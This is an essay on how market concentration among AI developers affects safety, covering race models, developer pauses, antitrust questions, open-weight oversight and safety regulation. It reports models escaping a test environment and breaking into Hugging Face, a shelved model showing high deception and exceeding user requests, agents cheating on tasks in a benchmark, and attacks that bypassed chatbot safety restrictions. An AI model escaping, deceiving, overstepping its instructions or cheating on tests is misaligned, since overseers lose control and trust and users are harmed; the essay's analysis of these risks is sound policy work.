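Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

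s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or every team's. The table uses their formulas with e set to 0.5. When µ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When µ is 6, that rise in capability gains it six times as much as dropping all its precautions.

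| What each team knows | Risk with µ = 1: two teams | Five teams | Risk with µ = 6: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams, the winner is unlikely to be weak.

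AI developers in 2026 are closest to the bottom row, because public tests show roughly how good each released model is. In that row, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2. Two evenly matched developers could therefore be more dangerous than five with one far ahead. By Demirer and colleagues' measure, margins at the frontier have shrunk, so a merger of two weaker developers might do little for safety.

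The model leaves out much of the actual industry. It has a single race with a single prize, and no customers, courts or regulators to punish a careless team. In practice, developers release new AI systems every few months, and a developer that loses one round can win the next. The model fits better if automated AI research soon gives the leader an advantage that nobody can overcome.

Vipra and Korinek's later paper qualifies the result in another way. A developer with few competitors earns higher profits, which can pay for larger models, and it may be able to corner the supply of chips and researchers. It could then reach dangerous capabilities sooner than several poorer developers would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the number of teams doesn't affect how fast the technology advances, so the model can't capture this possibility. Vipra and Korinek also warn that the profit motive may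 outlast a market leader's promises to put safety first.

### Can one developer afford to wait?

The cost of delaying a new model depends on what rivals do in the meantime. In an earlier example, a new model earned $2 billion a month above its running costs until rivals caught up after six months. If its developer waits two months and the rivals keep to their schedules, it loses $4 billion. A monopolist whose old model earns $1.5 billion a month would lose only $1 billion by waiting two months. If all the developers wait together, each still has six months before rivals catch up, but those months start later.

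In 2025, OpenAI accounted for this pressure in its safety framework, which allowed the company to "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

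OpenAI then slowed down alone. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August while it tightened security. OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that it posed a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

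In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

These delays are good evidence that a developer can wait even when it has strong competitors. But they were short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had to meet only its own standard. It wrote the framework that defined a critical risk, and it was rewriting that framework in August.

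Competition may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Researchers' threats to leave are more credible when other frontier developers want to hire them.

### A joint slowdown or a cartel?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Supporters of consolidation hope for this kind of cooperation, and it is hard to imagine 85 developers doing the same in a day.

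Carrying out the agreement is harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Like the studios in 1930, each developer also gains if it breaks the agreement while the others keep it. The statements of 12 September did not create an inspector or a penalty.

Competitors who agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, may also break antitrust law. Nine days after the announcements, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The developers have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request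 a ruse and want the safety talks structured differently.

The Production Code gives some reason for that suspicion, since Koppes describes it as the discipline every cartel needs. But if all cooperation were refused, any developer that delayed a release would bear the disadvantage alone. A narrow exemption could let developers agree on testing and release dates under a government official's supervision, but not on prices, customers or the treatment of newcomers. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Without the government, no official would be in place to object if those standards started to resemble AT&T's.

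Even a sincere agreement among the four would not bind other developers. In early December, Moonshot's best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier. If the four halted completely for about three months and Moonshot kept working at the same speed, it would catch up. But Moonshot's progress might also slow if it relies on the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges.

### Oversight of released weights

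Most safety rules are designed for developers that keep control of their models. A regulator can order such a developer to monitor requests, block dangerous ones, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic could disable Fable and Mythos for everybody in June because customers reached them only through services it could switch off. Moonshot could not do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it cannot delete other people's copies. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and run it where nobody records their requests.

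Governments still have three ways to regulate open-weight models. They can require tests before the developer publishes the weights, which is the only chance to stop the release. They can put duties on hosting companies, though there may be many to regulate, since Nagle and Yue found 16 offering a single DeepSeek model. They can also regulate large data centres, and the concentration of compute that worries competition authorities would make this easier. None of these measures would catch someone who runs a smaller model on a private computer.

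Released weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. Vipra and Korinek describe research that used Meta's Llama weights to find attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions in ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which shows that models from different companies can share a flaw. The research gave attackers a new tool, but it also helped the closed developers find a weakness they might have missed.

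### Shared failures

If many businesses depend on one model, they share its mistakes. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a model that misjudges demand for consumer goods because of gender stereotypes. Producers across the economy would then make too much of some things and too little of others. Someone who tampers with the training data could cause similar damage on purpose. A developer could also cut off the businesses that use its model, and many of them might not survive.

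Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year. If one developer serves everyone, there is a 5% chance that everyone is affected. If four developers each serve a quarter of users and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure rises to 18.5%, but the chance that all four fail in the same year is 1 in 160,000. The expected share of users affected is 5% in both cases.

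Fragmentation is therefore better if the damage depends on how many people use the model, as with biased advice or a service outage, but worse if a single failure anywhere could harm everyone. The damage from the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI's market share, and a small developer's model could have caused the same damage. With four developers, such an accident is nearly four times as likely in this example.

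Quirke and colleagues argue that many specialised models would be safer than a few large ones. A specialised model does fewer kinds of task, so it is easier to test, and separate "judge" models could check its answers. They cite Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, three judges are no better than one. The same attack worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which is a reason to doubt that AI models' mistakes are as independent as the theorem requires.

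Having several developers at least makes it possible to compare their models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

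These rates differ too much for competition to have forced every developer down to the same low standard. Competition has not raised the weaker developers to OpenAI's level either, perhaps because customers had no such comparison before December. The rates for Google's two models differ more than those for the three leading developers' best models, so an inspector would have to test each model instead of approving a company once. Consolidation would therefore reduce inspectors' work by less than the drop in the number of companies suggests.

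### Rules that work under either outcome

A safety rule is most likely to survive a change in market structure if it applies to models based on what they can do or how they were trained, regardless of who owns them. Under the FCC's equipment standard, for example, a small manufacturer and AT&T had to pass the same published tests, no matter how many manufacturers there were. For AI, an examiner with no stake in the result would need to run the tests, and would have to do so before release if the developer plans to publish the weights.

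Several existing laws apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company complies with both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). A developer subject to two sets of rules therefore does not necessarily need two separate safety programmes. Unlike OpenAI's older framework, this one depends on the legal thresholds for computing power.

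A computing threshold applies to newcomers and market leaders alike, but it becomes outdated. By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. If a model needs eight times the threshold today, a model trained two years later could match it while barely reaching the threshold. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold regularly, which would cover more developers, or add tests of what models can do.

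The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic could be fined about $2 billion, a serious threat even to a market leader. The Commission can use these powers whether there are three developers or thirty, though thirty would require more inspectors. The powers work less well against a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe and has already released its weights.

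The American federal government relies on a voluntary review, and Axios reported in August that officials had not published its details. New laws may change this approach. Transformer reported in November on proposals in California and on the FRONTIER Act, and wrote that the elections had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign any federal law.

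Requiring developers to report serious incidents would also be useful in either market. The public would learn about incidents that a powerful company in a concentrated market might prefer to keep quiet, and dozens of developers in a fragmented market could learn from an accident at one of them. Legal protection for employees who report problems matters most if the industry consolidates, because a researcher who falls out with one of two remaining employers has few other places to work.
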